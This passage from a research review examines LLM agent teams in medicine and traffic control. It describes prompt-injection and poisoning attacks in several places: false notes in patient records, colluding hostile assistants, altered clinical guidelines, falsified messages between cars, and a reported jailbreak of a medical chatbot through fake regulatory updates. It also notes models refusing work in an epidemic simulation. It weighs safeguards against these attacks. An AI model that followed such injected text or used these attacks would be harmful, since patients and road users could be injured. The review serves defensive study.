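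LLM agents struggle to outperform a formula when the input is only a few numbers. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following the car in front. The LLM team kept its gaps 7 centimetres more accurately, but its own results typically varied by at least that much between runs, and the formula matched speeds better. With GPT-4o, each car's agent cost about $17 per minute of driving.

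Conventional signals also respond at once, and some guarantee a maximum wait. Basic MaxPressure does not guarantee one, because it can keep giving the green light to longer queues while a single car waits on a side street. But its calculation takes only a few subtractions, and it performed within about 2% of CoLLMLight in Jinan. The best evidence for LLM signal agents comes from New York, where CoLLMLight beat MaxPressure by 25%.

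These tests give a language model little chance to use its main strength, which is interpreting text that no formula can process, such as an incident report that mentions a fuel spill in the left lane.

The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which models judged the severity of crashes from written accounts. The models did better when the prompt asked them to reason through the causes first. But the researchers had generated the accounts from tables of crash data, so real police reports may be harder to interpret.

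The researchers also had to reword labels such as "Fatal accident" because these could trigger the models' built-in safety restrictions. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues had agents manage a simulated epidemic, Qwen models frequently refused to answer if many of the simulated people were dying. A traffic agent with the same weakness could stop responding after a fatal crash, when operators especially need it.

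## What happens when someone feeds an agent false information?

An attacker can cause many of the failures that earlier sections described as accidents. False text in a patient's record, a clinical guideline or a message between cars can change what an agent team decides. Adding more agents gives little protection if they all read the same text or trust one another's summaries of it. Checking claims against independent evidence works much better, provided nobody has tampered with that evidence too. Almost all of these findings come from exam questions, invented cases, driving data or simulators. The exception is a security test of a company's live chatbot.

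### How false text reaches a whole team

An LLM receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can add text to the material may therefore be able to steer the model, an attack known as prompt injection. The added text may give the model an order or look like a colleague's opinion.

In a team, false text can also influence agents that never read the original source, because a summary can omit where a claim came from. If a patient falsely writes in a message that a specialist has doubled a dose, the agent that orders drugs may see the claim only as another agent's finding.

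Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested a more direct route, in which every agent reads the same false passage in a patient's record. They used 591 medical exam questions and eight kinds of passage. The table shows how often a correct answer changed to the wrong answer that the attacker wanted:

| System | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 28.7% | 52.2% |
| MDAgents, which uses one agent or a team depending on the case | 26.8% | 60.9% |
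| MedAgents, in which specialists discuss until they agree | 21.7% | Not reported |

Discussion helped MedAgents a little, but MDAgents with Llama did worse than Llama alone. The false passage pushed the agents towards the same mistake, which a vote cannot correct. Most agents in a Llama team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of records without the passage and in almost two-thirds with it. In one case, MDAgents recommended a preventive drug for a newborn exposed to HIV, but switched to recommending reassurance after someone added a note citing expert consensus.

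If an attacker controls only one agent, the others still have a clean record and can disagree with it. One hostile agent may still mislead the whole team, according to *TAMAS* (2025), a set of security tests for agent teams. The team's structure also matters. In *MedSentry*, Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025) tested medical teams of five with an agent that invented citations and evidence. Teams that shared everything in a common pool were highly vulnerable, while decentralised teams were less so.

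### When the advisers agree on a lie

*Many-to-One Adversarial Consensus* (Bashir, Han and Shamszaman, 2025) tested a more extreme attack, in which every assistant is hostile. A "doctor" agent answered 50 questions about common treatments with advice from four assistants, which all recommended the same wrong drug. In one example, the correct treatment for high blood pressure was lisinopril, but the assistants cited vague safety concerns and agreed on hydroxyzine, an antihistamine. The doctor agent acknowledged that guidelines favoured lisinopril, but prescribed hydroxyzine because the assistants agreed on it.

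| Doctor agent | Harmful recommendations |
|---|---|
| Always follows the assistants when more than three agree | 100% |
| Has instructions to respect the majority | 98% |
| Has no instructions about the majority | 98% |
| Respects the majority, but a verifier agent checks the result against guidelines | 0% |

The 100% figure follows from the design because that doctor agent had to obey the assistants. The result for the agent with no instructions about the majority is also hard to interpret. Bashir and colleagues counted any departure from the reference answer as harmful, even a different dose, and this agent often named the right drug with the wrong dose. They did not report how it performed with honest assistants, so it might have made some of these errors anyway.

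The verifier restored full accuracy, but it had access to the correct answers. The experiment shows that a checker with a reliable source and the power to overrule the team can overturn a false consensus, but not how often a real verifier would find the right guideline and apply it correctly. ChatGPT generated the questions and answers, which were probably tidier than real patients' problems.

### When the guideline is false

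A verifier that reads a corrupted guideline could overrule a doctor agent that was right. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would notice such corruption. The researchers gave 21 models 500 invented hospital cases, each with two versions of a guideline extract, one authentic and one with a single misleading change. The models had to choose the more trustworthy version.

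They chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions, only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing. The results varied widely with the type of change:

| Change to the guideline | Models chose the altered version |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Reason not to give the drug removed | 54.9% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Fake citation added | 39.3% |
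| Version marked as outdated | 11.9% |

The models usually noticed an outdated version, but they did worse than chance on the changes most likely to injure a patient, such as deleted warnings, which leave no odd wording behind. In 67% of their errors, the models described the two versions as equivalent.

The order of the extracts mattered even more than the choice of model. Models picked the first extract 73% of the time. They were right in 82% of cases when the authentic version came first, but in only 37% when the altered version did. A second agent with the same tendency would probably repeat the mistake if it saw the extracts in the same order. Showing a model the extracts in both orders would expose many of these errors, because its choice would change.

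Omar and colleagues tested single models that could not look anything up. An agent that could retrieve the original from the publisher's website might do better. But a hospital's verifier may have only the corrupted copy and nothing to compare it against, which could make its task harder than the one in the experiment.

### Checking claims against the patient

Sakib and colleagues avoid relying on a guideline by checking the record against itself. Their defence starts after the team has given an answer:

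1. A small model labels each sentence in the record as a finding, such as a symptom or test result, or as a judgment, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model checks whether any of the judgments could have influenced the team's answer.
3. If so, the larger model compares every judgment with the findings, using its own medical knowledge.
4. The software deletes unsupported judgments, and the team answers again.

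This defence cut the attack's success rate on the exam questions to between 4% and 7% and lowered accuracy without an attack by less than one percentage point. Older defences mostly screen for hidden instructions, so they missed notes that merely sounded authoritative. Even with the best older defence, a false claim of expert consensus misled MDAgents in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama.

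The separate check works because a model can often detect a false claim that it would otherwise follow. When Sakib and colleagues asked models to compare the false passage with the patient's findings, the models rejected the passage in 84–89% of the cases where it had misled them.

On a smaller set of 100 questions, an attacker who could see the system's answer and rewrite the passage up to five times still succeeded in 27–35% of cases, compared with 54–84% without the defence.

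The defence also discards good advice. On one set of very hard questions, a truthful note raised MDAgents' accuracy from 37% to 83%, but with the defence, accuracy reached only 52%. The checker tends to delete expert advice when the team needs it most, because it cannot confirm information it does not already have. It also treats all findings as true, so if an attacker changes a potassium result instead of adding an opinion, the false number becomes part of the evidence.

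### The security test of Doctronic's chatbot

Another way to limit the damage is to keep important decisions out of the chatbot's control. Doctronic says its Utah prescription pilot does this. In March 2026, the security company Mindgard published a test of Doctronic's public chatbot, which is separate from the pilot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that the testers used fake regulatory updates to make the chatbot recommend three times the usual dose of the painkiller OxyContin. They also got it to recommend methamphetamine as a treatment and repeat false claims about vaccines. Mindgard said it had alerted Doctronic in January and that the flaws persisted.

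In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle replied that the Utah system is "structurally different". It checks doses against outside databases, and the pilot's limits rule out controlled drugs such as OxyContin. Pavelle also said the manipulation affected only the testers' own session. Utah's AI office agreed that the findings did not reflect the system used in the pilot.

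This is a good answer to the OxyContin example, because a chatbot cannot add a drug to a fixed list by claiming that the rules have changed. It is a weaker answer for information that comes only from the conversation, such as whether the patient has side effects. Mindgard's researchers warned that a malicious user might influence refill recommendations or medical summaries. That risk matters more once doctors stop approving each renewal in advance.

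The test therefore does not show whether the Utah system is secure. Mindgard did not test it, and its founder told MedCity News that the company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Mindgard also sells security tools, so it benefits from publicity about such flaws.

### False messages between cars

Cars that exchange messages can warn one another about hazards that only one of them can see. In *SafeCoop*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when those messages are missing, old or false. They simulated four cars, each controlled by an LLM agent, in 32 difficult driving scenarios. The agents told one another about the road, nearby objects and their own plans in ordinary language.

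The driving score multiplies the share of the route that a car completes by a penalty for each collision or other violation. For example, a car that completes 80% of its route and hits one other vehicle scores 80 × 0.6 = 48. The average results were:

| Messages between cars | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 55.94 | 72% | 0.51 |
| None, by design | 34.72 | 56% | 1.04 |
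| Partly or completely lost | 39.60 | 58% | 1.49 |
| Delayed or repeated | 42.30 | 58% | 0.58 |
| Falsified | 30.31 | 43% | 0.55 |
| Falsified, with defences | 51.27 | 63% | 0.49 |

Cars that received falsified messages scored lower than cars that drove without messages, mainly because they completed less of their routes. However, they hit other vehicles about half as often per kilometre.

Lost messages were more dangerous. They almost tripled vehicle collisions, from 0.51 to 1.49 per kilometre, and raised pedestrian collisions from 0.37 to 0.88. Both rates were higher than for cars that never exchanged messages, possibly because an agent treats a missing warning as a sign that the road is clear. An attacker could cause this failure by jamming the radio signal, without reading or changing any messages.

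Small differences in the driving score should be interpreted cautiously. When Gao and colleagues added 4,096 meaningless characters to the agents' input, the score for cars driving alone rose 5.3 points, from 34.72 to 40.02, possibly because longer input gave the models more computation. That change is larger than the 4.4-point gap between the scores with falsified messages and with no messages. The drop of almost 26 points between the scores with honest and falsified messages is much stronger evidence of harm.

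The defence uses three agents to check incoming messages:

- A **firewall agent** looks for harmful information or malicious intent.
- A **perception agent** compares the message with the car's own camera image.
- A **consensus agent** compares it with messages from other cars, the receiving car's own description and the sender's earlier messages.

Each of the three agents gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and the car ignores the sender if the average is above 2.5. No agent can block a message alone, because if one gives the maximum score of 5 and the other two give 1, the average is only 2.33.

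The camera check is weakest for hazards the receiving car cannot see, which is when a warning from another car is most useful. If a child is standing behind a parked truck, another car's message might save the child's life, but the receiving car's camera cannot confirm it. An attacker can also create fake vehicles to outvote the real ones.

The defence recovered most of the score lost to falsified messages, but it was far from perfect at identifying corrupted senders or channels, with F1 scores of 62% for falsified messages, 67% when the attacker also invented vehicles, and 33% for delayed or repeated messages. An old message is hard to detect because it was true when the car sent it. Gao and colleagues suggest checking timestamps, which ordinary software could do quickly. They did not test whether the defence improved driving when messages were lost, because a filter cannot restore a message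 that never arrived.

As in many traffic simulations, the cars stood still while the models ran. The checks took 0.7 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model. Gao and colleagues say that real-time driving requires a response within 20 to 500 milliseconds, so none of the models was fast enough.

Digital signatures can solve part of the problem by showing which vehicle sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since. But a correctly signed message can still contain unsafe text, as Dewangan and Msahli (2026) point out in *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems*. For example, a vehicle with valid credentials could sign a false warning about a blocked road.

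Attackers can also mislead a model by altering the measurements it receives. In *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats*, Wang and Liu (2025) changed one measurement of a surrounding vehicle, such as its sideways speed, in recorded highway data. This increased the model's error in predicting a car's position by 29% and cut its F1 score for predicting lane changes by 12%. The false values were physically plausible, and a filter that looks for suspicious wording would miss them. Training the model to reason step by step made it more resistant.

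### Few mobility studies test for attacks

Researchers who build LLM systems for transport rarely test them against such attacks. Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026), in *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, reviewed 35 papers on uses such as traffic management, route planning and fleet dispatch. Only two included any security measures, and only one contained even a partial vulnerability assessment. On a scale from 1 (not mentioned) to 5 (fully assessed and integrated), the papers averaged 3.0 for measuring accuracy but 1.1 for adversarial testing, in which researchers deliberately try to make a system fail. Only one paper took concrete steps to protect privacy.

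GPT models appeared in 19 of the papers and Llama models in 11. Conti and colleagues warn that a weakness in either family could therefore affect many transport systems at once. Their sample does not include dedicated security studies such as *SafeCoop*, so it understates how much researchers know about attacks. It does suggest that little of this knowledge has reached the people designing the systems.

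## Which safeguards have been tried, and did they work?

Fixed rules have the clearest record among the safeguards researchers have tried. They reliably stop errors that someone has written a rule for, but they miss harmful actions that break no rule. A second language model can catch some of the rest, unless it misses the same errors as the model it checks. Hospitals and cities can also restrict what agents may do and keep a way to stop them, but most of these controls are only recommendations so far. The results come from traffic simulators, benchmark questions, business paperwork, and invented or stored patient cases.

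### Rules that every action must pass

A rule-based filter is ordinary software that sits between the model and the equipment. *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (Shi, 2026) describes one for a traffic signal. A small forecasting network, which is not a language model, predicts queues for the next minute and proposes a phase. When queues grow suddenly or two phases look almost equally good, an LLM reviews the proposal and may recommend a change.

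The filter then checks the recommendation against fixed limits. Green lights must last 10 to 45 seconds and yellow lights 3 seconds, with further restrictions when a pedestrian or an emergency vehicle needs to cross. If the recommendation breaks a limit, the filter changes it to the nearest permitted action or reverts to the forecaster's proposal.

Suppose east–west traffic has had a green light for 6 seconds when the LLM recommends a northbound green as well, because of a long northbound queue. The two streams would collide, and this combination is not on the filter's list of permitted phases, so the filter keeps the east–west light green and the northbound light red. If the LLM then recommends switching to north–south, which is on the list, the filter waits 4 seconds to complete the minimum green and adds 3 seconds of yellow. The northbound cars get their green after 7 seconds, regardless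 of how urgent the LLM's explanation sounds.

Such a filter works even if the model performs badly, as long as the rules are complete and the software has the correct state of the lights. How much it would improve safety in practice is unknown. Shi labels the paper's results "illustrative" and says real simulation outputs should replace them.

### Leaving routine control to conventional software

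Wei, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Virtual Traffic Police*, keep the LLM further away from the lights. A conventional controller chooses every phase, and the LLM only adjusts the controller's settings after an incident. One of the two controllers they tested is a version of MaxPressure that weights each queue difference before it picks the phase with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(p) = \sum_{(i,j) \in p} c_{ij}\, w_{ij}$$

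Here $w_{ij}$ is the queue difference between lane $i$ and the road $j$ it leads into, and the weight $c_{ij}$ represents how quickly the lane can release cars. If a crash blocks a lane, its queue keeps growing, so the formula keeps giving it green time that no car can use. The LLM can prevent this by reading the incident report and setting the lane's weight to zero.

The controller still chooses from its usual phases, so a wrong weight cannot create a conflicting green. It also does not need a new answer from the LLM each time the lights change.

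The researchers simulated one busy intersection for an hour. After a crash that blocked a whole approach, the LLM's adjustments cut the average delay with MaxPressure from 306 to 232 seconds. When roadworks caused a partial closure, the delay fell only from 140 to 135 seconds. The LLM could consult six past incident reports, three on crashes and three on roadworks.

It had no reports on slow pedestrians, and that test shows how a signal can obey every timing rule and still endanger someone. The minimum green was 30 seconds, which suits people who walk at 1.3 metres per second. In that time they can cover 39 metres, but an elderly person walking at 0.7 metres per second covers only 21. The table shows the share of elderly pedestrians who finished crossing before the green ended:

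| Control of the signal | With DeepSeek-V3 | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure without an LLM | 30% | 30% |
| MaxPressure adjusted by an LLM with a basic prompt | 4% | 16% |
| Full system, first encounter | 84% | 98% |
| Full system, second encounter | 99% | 99% |

With only a basic prompt, the LLMs left more people in the road than the conventional controller did. A filter that checked the minimum green time would have approved those actions. The city could set a longer minimum, but drivers would then wait longer even when nobody was crossing, and the next unforeseen case would need another rule.

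The full system improves between encounters because an LLM also reviews each adjustment. The published algorithm stores the LLM's verdict in a database for future use, but the verdict does not stop the new settings from taking effect, so the first encounter is a weak point. With GPT-4o and MaxPressure, ambulances in heavy traffic lost an average of 71 seconds the first time and 6 the second, compared with 98 without an LLM. But an unforeseen incident is always a first encounter, and a real second incident would rarely match the first as closely as it did in this test. Wei and colleagues leave a safety filter to future work.

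### Rules for a clinical model

Medical advice is harder to check with rules because it is free text. Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, address this by making the model fill in a short form with each answer. The form gives the type of action, a confidence level, any missing information and the patient number that the model used to request records. A supervisor program then applies 15 fixed rules, including these:

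- An answer to a patient may not contain a diagnosis or recommend a treatment.
- An answer labelled as general education may not give a specific drug dose.
- A treatment recommendation needs at least one source that the model looked up with a tool.
- The patient number in a records request must match the current patient.

A mismatched patient number blocks the answer at once. For most other rule violations, the supervisor returns the answer to the model that wrote it, with instructions for repairing it. After two failed repairs, the case goes to a clinician.

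The researchers tested five models on 200 invented cases in two ways. With a handoff, a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider" replaced every answer that the supervisor blocked or escalated. Without a handoff, the user received the model's answer anyway. The first three columns of figures show how often an answer that broke a rule reached the user:

| Model | No supervisor | Supervisor with handoff | Supervisor without handoff | Answers withheld with handoff |
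|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 65% | 2.5% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama 8B | 62.5% | 1% | 35% | 35% |
| Meditron 7B | 24% | 3.5% | 20.5% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 0% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5% | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

The remaining risk depends on both the model and how a hospital deploys the supervisor. All five models look safe with a handoff, but without one, Qwen breaks the rules about 100 times as often as Sonnet. Fewer than 10% of Qwen's repairs succeeded because it often filled in the form incorrectly, and the supervisor cannot guide a repair without a readable form.

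Llama had a different weakness, apparently giving the wrong patient number in about a third of cases. The supervisor blocked 34.5% of its answers, and in this set-up only a mismatched patient number triggers a block. The same rule would stop an agent from requesting the wrong Maria Lopez's record, but it would miss a mislabelled result.

Handing requests to clinicians for safety takes up staff time. A service with 200 requests a day would send 97 to clinicians if it used Qwen, but only 3 if it used Sonnet. We can't tell from the study how many of these handoffs would be false alarms. A physician later reviewed 20 intercepted cases but saw only the replacement messages, not the answers that the supervisor had withheld. None of the messages was harmful in itself, but all 20 lacked critical information. For example, advising a patient with stroke symptoms to consult a provider may comply with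 every rule but still delay urgent treatment.

More seriously, an answer can follow the rules and still be medically wrong. The researchers also tested a larger Llama model on 2,935 cases built from 645 patient encounters at three hospital sites. The supervisor released 98% of the answers, and none of those broke its rules. But the physician read 30 of the released answers and found 5 potentially harmful, including 2 that could have been catastrophic. The errors involved misread laboratory results, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug.

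One reviewer checked 30 answers, so the true share of released answers that could harm a patient could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%. Even at 7%, about 70 of every 1,000 released answers could harm a patient while the automated measure recorded no violations. Wu and colleagues also tried a small trained classifier that predicted which answers were risky, but it missed its accuracy target and gave no benefit beyond the rules.

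### A second model that corrects the first

Rules cannot judge medical reasoning or foresee every traffic problem, so several designs give that job to another language model. *A Dual Large Language Models Architecture with Herald Guided Prompts* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes HeraldLight, which uses the second model mainly to train the first. A small Llama model chooses the traffic-light phase and its duration at each intersection, using software that forecasts queues. ChatGPT reviews the faulty decisions and writes corrections, and the researchers retrain the small model on them. The published algorithm carries out each decision before ChatGPT reviews it, so the review can prevent later errors but not the current one.

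In a busy simulated network in Hangzhou, the share of incoherent, repetitive or rule-breaking outputs fell from 9.23% to 0.163% (9 in 5,525). This is a large improvement, but if 196 intersections each made one decision every 20 seconds, that rate would produce about one faulty output a minute, which a rule-based filter would still have to catch.

The corrections improved traffic much less. The average trip in the same network fell from 304 to 298 seconds, because a well-formed decision can still be a poor one. Across five tests in Jinan and Hangzhou, HeraldLight produced slightly shorter trips than DynamicLight, a conventional method that also varies the length of the green. But cars waited longer at intersections in all five tests, and in the busiest Hangzhou test they waited an average of 120 seconds, compared with 54 under DynamicLight. HeraldLight needed about 9 seconds to decide for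 a batch of roughly three intersections, which is longer than the 5-second yellow and all-red period between greens.

### When the checker has the same blind spots

Suppose an agent is wrong in 10% of cases and a checker catches 80% of its errors. Only 2% of cases then end in an error. But if the checker has the same blind spot for half of the agent's errors, it misses all of those and a fifth of the others:

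$$0.10 \times (0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2) = 0.06$$

The team is now wrong in 6% of cases, three times as many as before, even though the checker is just as good at catching the errors it can recognise.

HeraldLight shows how such overlap can arise. ChatGPT wrote the examples that the small model first learned from, and later reviewed that model's mistakes. If the examples contained a recurring error, ChatGPT might well approve the same error in the small model's output. Both models also receive the same queue forecasts. If a broken detector reports an empty lane, the small model may skip that lane and ChatGPT may approve the decision.

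Using a checker from another company helps with bad habits, although different models still make many of the same mistakes. It does not help with the broken detector, which a checker can catch only if it has its own evidence, such as a second camera. The guideline verifier and SafeCoop's camera check both compared claims with an outside source in this way.

### Sending harder cases up a hierarchy

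Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, modelled their safeguard on a hospital's hierarchy. The system assigns roles such as nurse, physician and specialist to agents in up to three tiers. Each agent reports a risk level, a confidence score and its reasons, and may ask for escalation. A single request sends the case to the next tier, which may return it with comments. A final agent reads all the opinions and gives the answer.

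The researchers compared this design with simpler ones on several safety benchmarks. These are the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro on four of them, where higher is better:

| Method | Safe answers to provocative medical prompts | Health safety questions | Ethical triage choices | Resistance to misleading images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 48.5% | 90.8% | 53.2% | 84.7% |
| One model playing every role | 57.9% | 87.0% | 55.1% | 89.2% |
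| Majority vote | 54.4% | 85.2% | 54.1% | 78.6% |
| Debate | 60.6% | 86.0% | 55.5% | 87.4% |
| Tiered review | 64.6% | 92.0% | 62.0% | 90.3% |

Tiered review did best on all four tests, but some of its leads were no larger than the variation between runs. With misleading images, it beat one model playing every role by only 1.1 points, so part of the benefit may come from the role instructions. The triage test measures whether the team chooses the action that fits a stated ethical priority when resources are scarce, not whether it recognises an urgent patient.

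Kim and colleagues found that a tiered system was safer with the strongest model in the first tier and cheaper models above it than with the reverse order. Putting the strongest model first worked almost as well as using it in every tier, and removing the first tier's agents harmed performance most. This is probably because the top tier receives only the cases that lower tiers escalate. If the first tier misses 30% of dangerous cases, even a perfect specialist at the top cannot help with them.

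Easy escalation creates the opposite problem. Suppose three agents each independently raise a false alarm in 10% of routine cases. If any one of them can trigger escalation, 27% of routine cases will go up a tier. Requiring two requests would cut this to about 3%, but the team would then fail to escalate a real danger that only one agent noticed.

The hierarchy also depends on agents reporting risk honestly. Safety fell as the researchers added more agents instructed to play down risks and resist escalation, although it fell less than in two other team designs. The highest reviewer can also be a person. In a small study, feedback from doctors raised the system's triage accuracy from 40% to 60%.

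### Running every step several times

Redundancy is the safeguard that relies most on extra models. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) split a job into small steps and have different models carry out each step five times. Software groups the answers that mean the same thing, and another LLM picks the best answer from the largest group. If the vote is close, the system collects up to 13 answers.

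The researchers work for Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents, and they tested the design on business tasks such as checking invoices and analysing contracts. They report that for models with a 5% error rate per step, the rate fell to 0.11% with five answers and to 3.4 errors per million steps, the "Six Sigma" standard from manufacturing, with up to 13 answers.

The paper's own analysis casts doubt on that result. The 0.11% is close to what the formula for independent errors gives, but the paper also estimates that errors from different model families have a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.08. For correlated errors, it gives an upper limit of

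$$(1-\rho)\,P_{\text{ind}} + \rho\,p$$

where $p$ is one model's error rate and $P_{\text{ind}}$ is the voting error if mistakes were independent. With 13 answers, $P_{\text{ind}}$ is almost zero, so the limit is about 0.08 × 5%, or 0.4%. That is 4,000 errors per million, more than 1,000 times the headline figure. It would still be a twelvefold improvement on a single model.

The system collects extra answers only when the models disagree, which happened in about 11% of steps. These answers therefore cannot correct a bias that all five models share, because the vote looks decisive and the step goes ahead. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

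Voting also made each step take about 47% longer, even with the five answers generated in parallel, because the system had to wait for the slowest model. The method suits tasks with one clearly correct answer, such as adding up an invoice. It is less suited to open medical judgments, and simple majority voting scored below a single model on two of the four clinical benchmarks in the table above.

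### Controls that the organisation has to provide

Filters and checkers do not settle who may give an agent access to patient records, who can switch it off or who keeps the logs. Reid and colleagues set out a range of controls for these problems in their August 2026 framework, but leave each organisation to choose according to its own risks. Applying their three levels of governance to a hospital's agent team gives roughly these options:

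| Control | The hospital runs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The hospital sets every agent's limits | Each organisation limits its own agents under the agreement | The hospital treats every outside request as untrusted |
| Identity | The hospital keeps its own register | Partners use a shared register | Participants may adopt a public standard |
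| Logging | One log can cover the whole case | Partners share logs if the agreement requires it | The hospital sees only its own side |
| Shutdown | The hospital can stop the whole team | The hospital needs its partners to stop their agents | The hospital can stop its own agents and refuse contact |
| Rollback | The hospital can restore an earlier state | Partners must reverse their own steps | Outsiders may reverse nothing |

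Reid and colleagues say that when one agent creates another, the new agent should generally receive only a subset of its creator's permissions. They also borrow the separation of duties from human organisations, so that no one can both start and approve an important action. In a hospital, the agent that proposes a dose could not also approve it.

Rollback does not help with irreversible actions such as giving a drug. A cancellation window is more useful for these because it delays the order so that someone can stop it. A ten-minute delay would rarely matter for a routine prescription renewal, but it could seriously harm a stroke patient who needs a clot-dissolving drug, and it would be useless for a traffic signal.

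The framework emphasizes structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. For the unconscious man in the ambulance, the form could require a weight, a source and a time. If the source were missing, ordinary software could reject the handoff before the dosing agent saw it. But the software would still accept the form if the intake agent wrote "measured" as the source of a weight that the crew had guessed.

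Reid and colleagues drew on published research and discussions with companies, and did not run trials. Some of their controls have experimental support from other studies. The clinical supervisor included a test of patient matching, and benchmark studies have found modest gains from mixing models. The framework also cites a study of a planning pipeline in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, which supports checking work early. Shared agent registers, shutdown procedures, rollback and cancellation windows are still only recommendations for hospital and traffic teams, and their effects on patients and road users have not been measured.

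Many companies already use a simpler safeguard: limiting how much the agents interact. Reid and colleagues report that customer-facing systems often run only one agent at a time and pass on the customer's original request in full, which leaves few opportunities for a faulty handoff. They also advise organisations to consider whether a fixed sequence of steps could do the job without an autonomous agent. Such a system is easier to test but adapts less well when a case does not fit the sequence.

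## Can clinicians and operators catch the errors, and who is answerable?

Most designs for agent teams leave a person in charge, such as a doctor who approves each prescription or an operator who watches a city's traffic signals. Experiments suggest that AI advice usually improves doctors' decisions, but doctors also accept some of its mistakes, especially when the advice looks well supported. Operators may also find that many agents need help at once. If the person in charge misses an error, it is often unclear who is liable.

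To stop an error, a clinician or operator has to notice it, understand it, decide to overrule the agents and act in time. For the unconscious man in the ambulance, a doctor would have to notice that "80 kg" has no source, find out that the crew guessed it, and reject the dose before a nurse gives the drug. If the doctor had a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the four steps, and the steps were independent, the doctor would stop only about 66% of such errors.

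### Do doctors use good advice?

The NOHARM study of medical advice, by Wu and colleagues, also included a randomised experiment with 101 US doctors. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients: two without AI, two with a chat window running GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. The doctors scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than many AI systems working alone.

One reason is that doctors who used the assistant often left out its good suggestions. They sent it only 1.8 messages per case on average, and those who sent more did not write better plans. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the assistant's. The doctors and the AI therefore made partly different mistakes, which is what a hospital would want from a human reviewer.

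The scoring may exaggerate the doctors' weaknesses. It rewards complete written plans, so a doctor who left out some follow-up advice because it seemed obvious lost points. The experiment also tested one assistant, not a team of agents.

Omissions, the most common severe errors in the AI systems' advice, are particularly hard to notice. A doctor can check every item on a list without realising that a crucial test is missing. It might help if doctors form their own opinion before reading the AI's. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform AI alone.

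### When the advice is wrong

In summer 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included instruction on evaluating AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

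Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if both groups did equally well on the rest, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

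Cited sources can make wrong advice more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatologists answered 16 questions each. After answering each question alone, they saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

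What they did when they disagreed with the AI depended heavily on the sources:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Trusting a supporting source is usually sensible. The AI was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors thought a source supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. But the same habit led doctors to abandon 15 of the 23 correct answers in the bottom left cell. With only 23 answers, the true rate could be quite different. The doctors also did not see the same questions with and without sources, so some of the wrong answers may have been more plausible.

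Two studies of pathologists using image-analysis models, not LLM agents, found very different rates of harm from the models' advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), while right advice corrected a wrong judgment in only 29. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

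In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer reduced accuracy in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%), mainly because the model was wrong just 120 times, and pathologists resisted most of those errors. A more accurate AI can therefore protect patients even if people check it no better than before. However, Wu and colleagues warn that people may check a reliable system less carefully and miss its rare mistakes.

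Explaining the AI's advice may not be enough to help clinicians catch its errors. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the AI supplied visual explanations.

### Why a unanimous panel is persuasive

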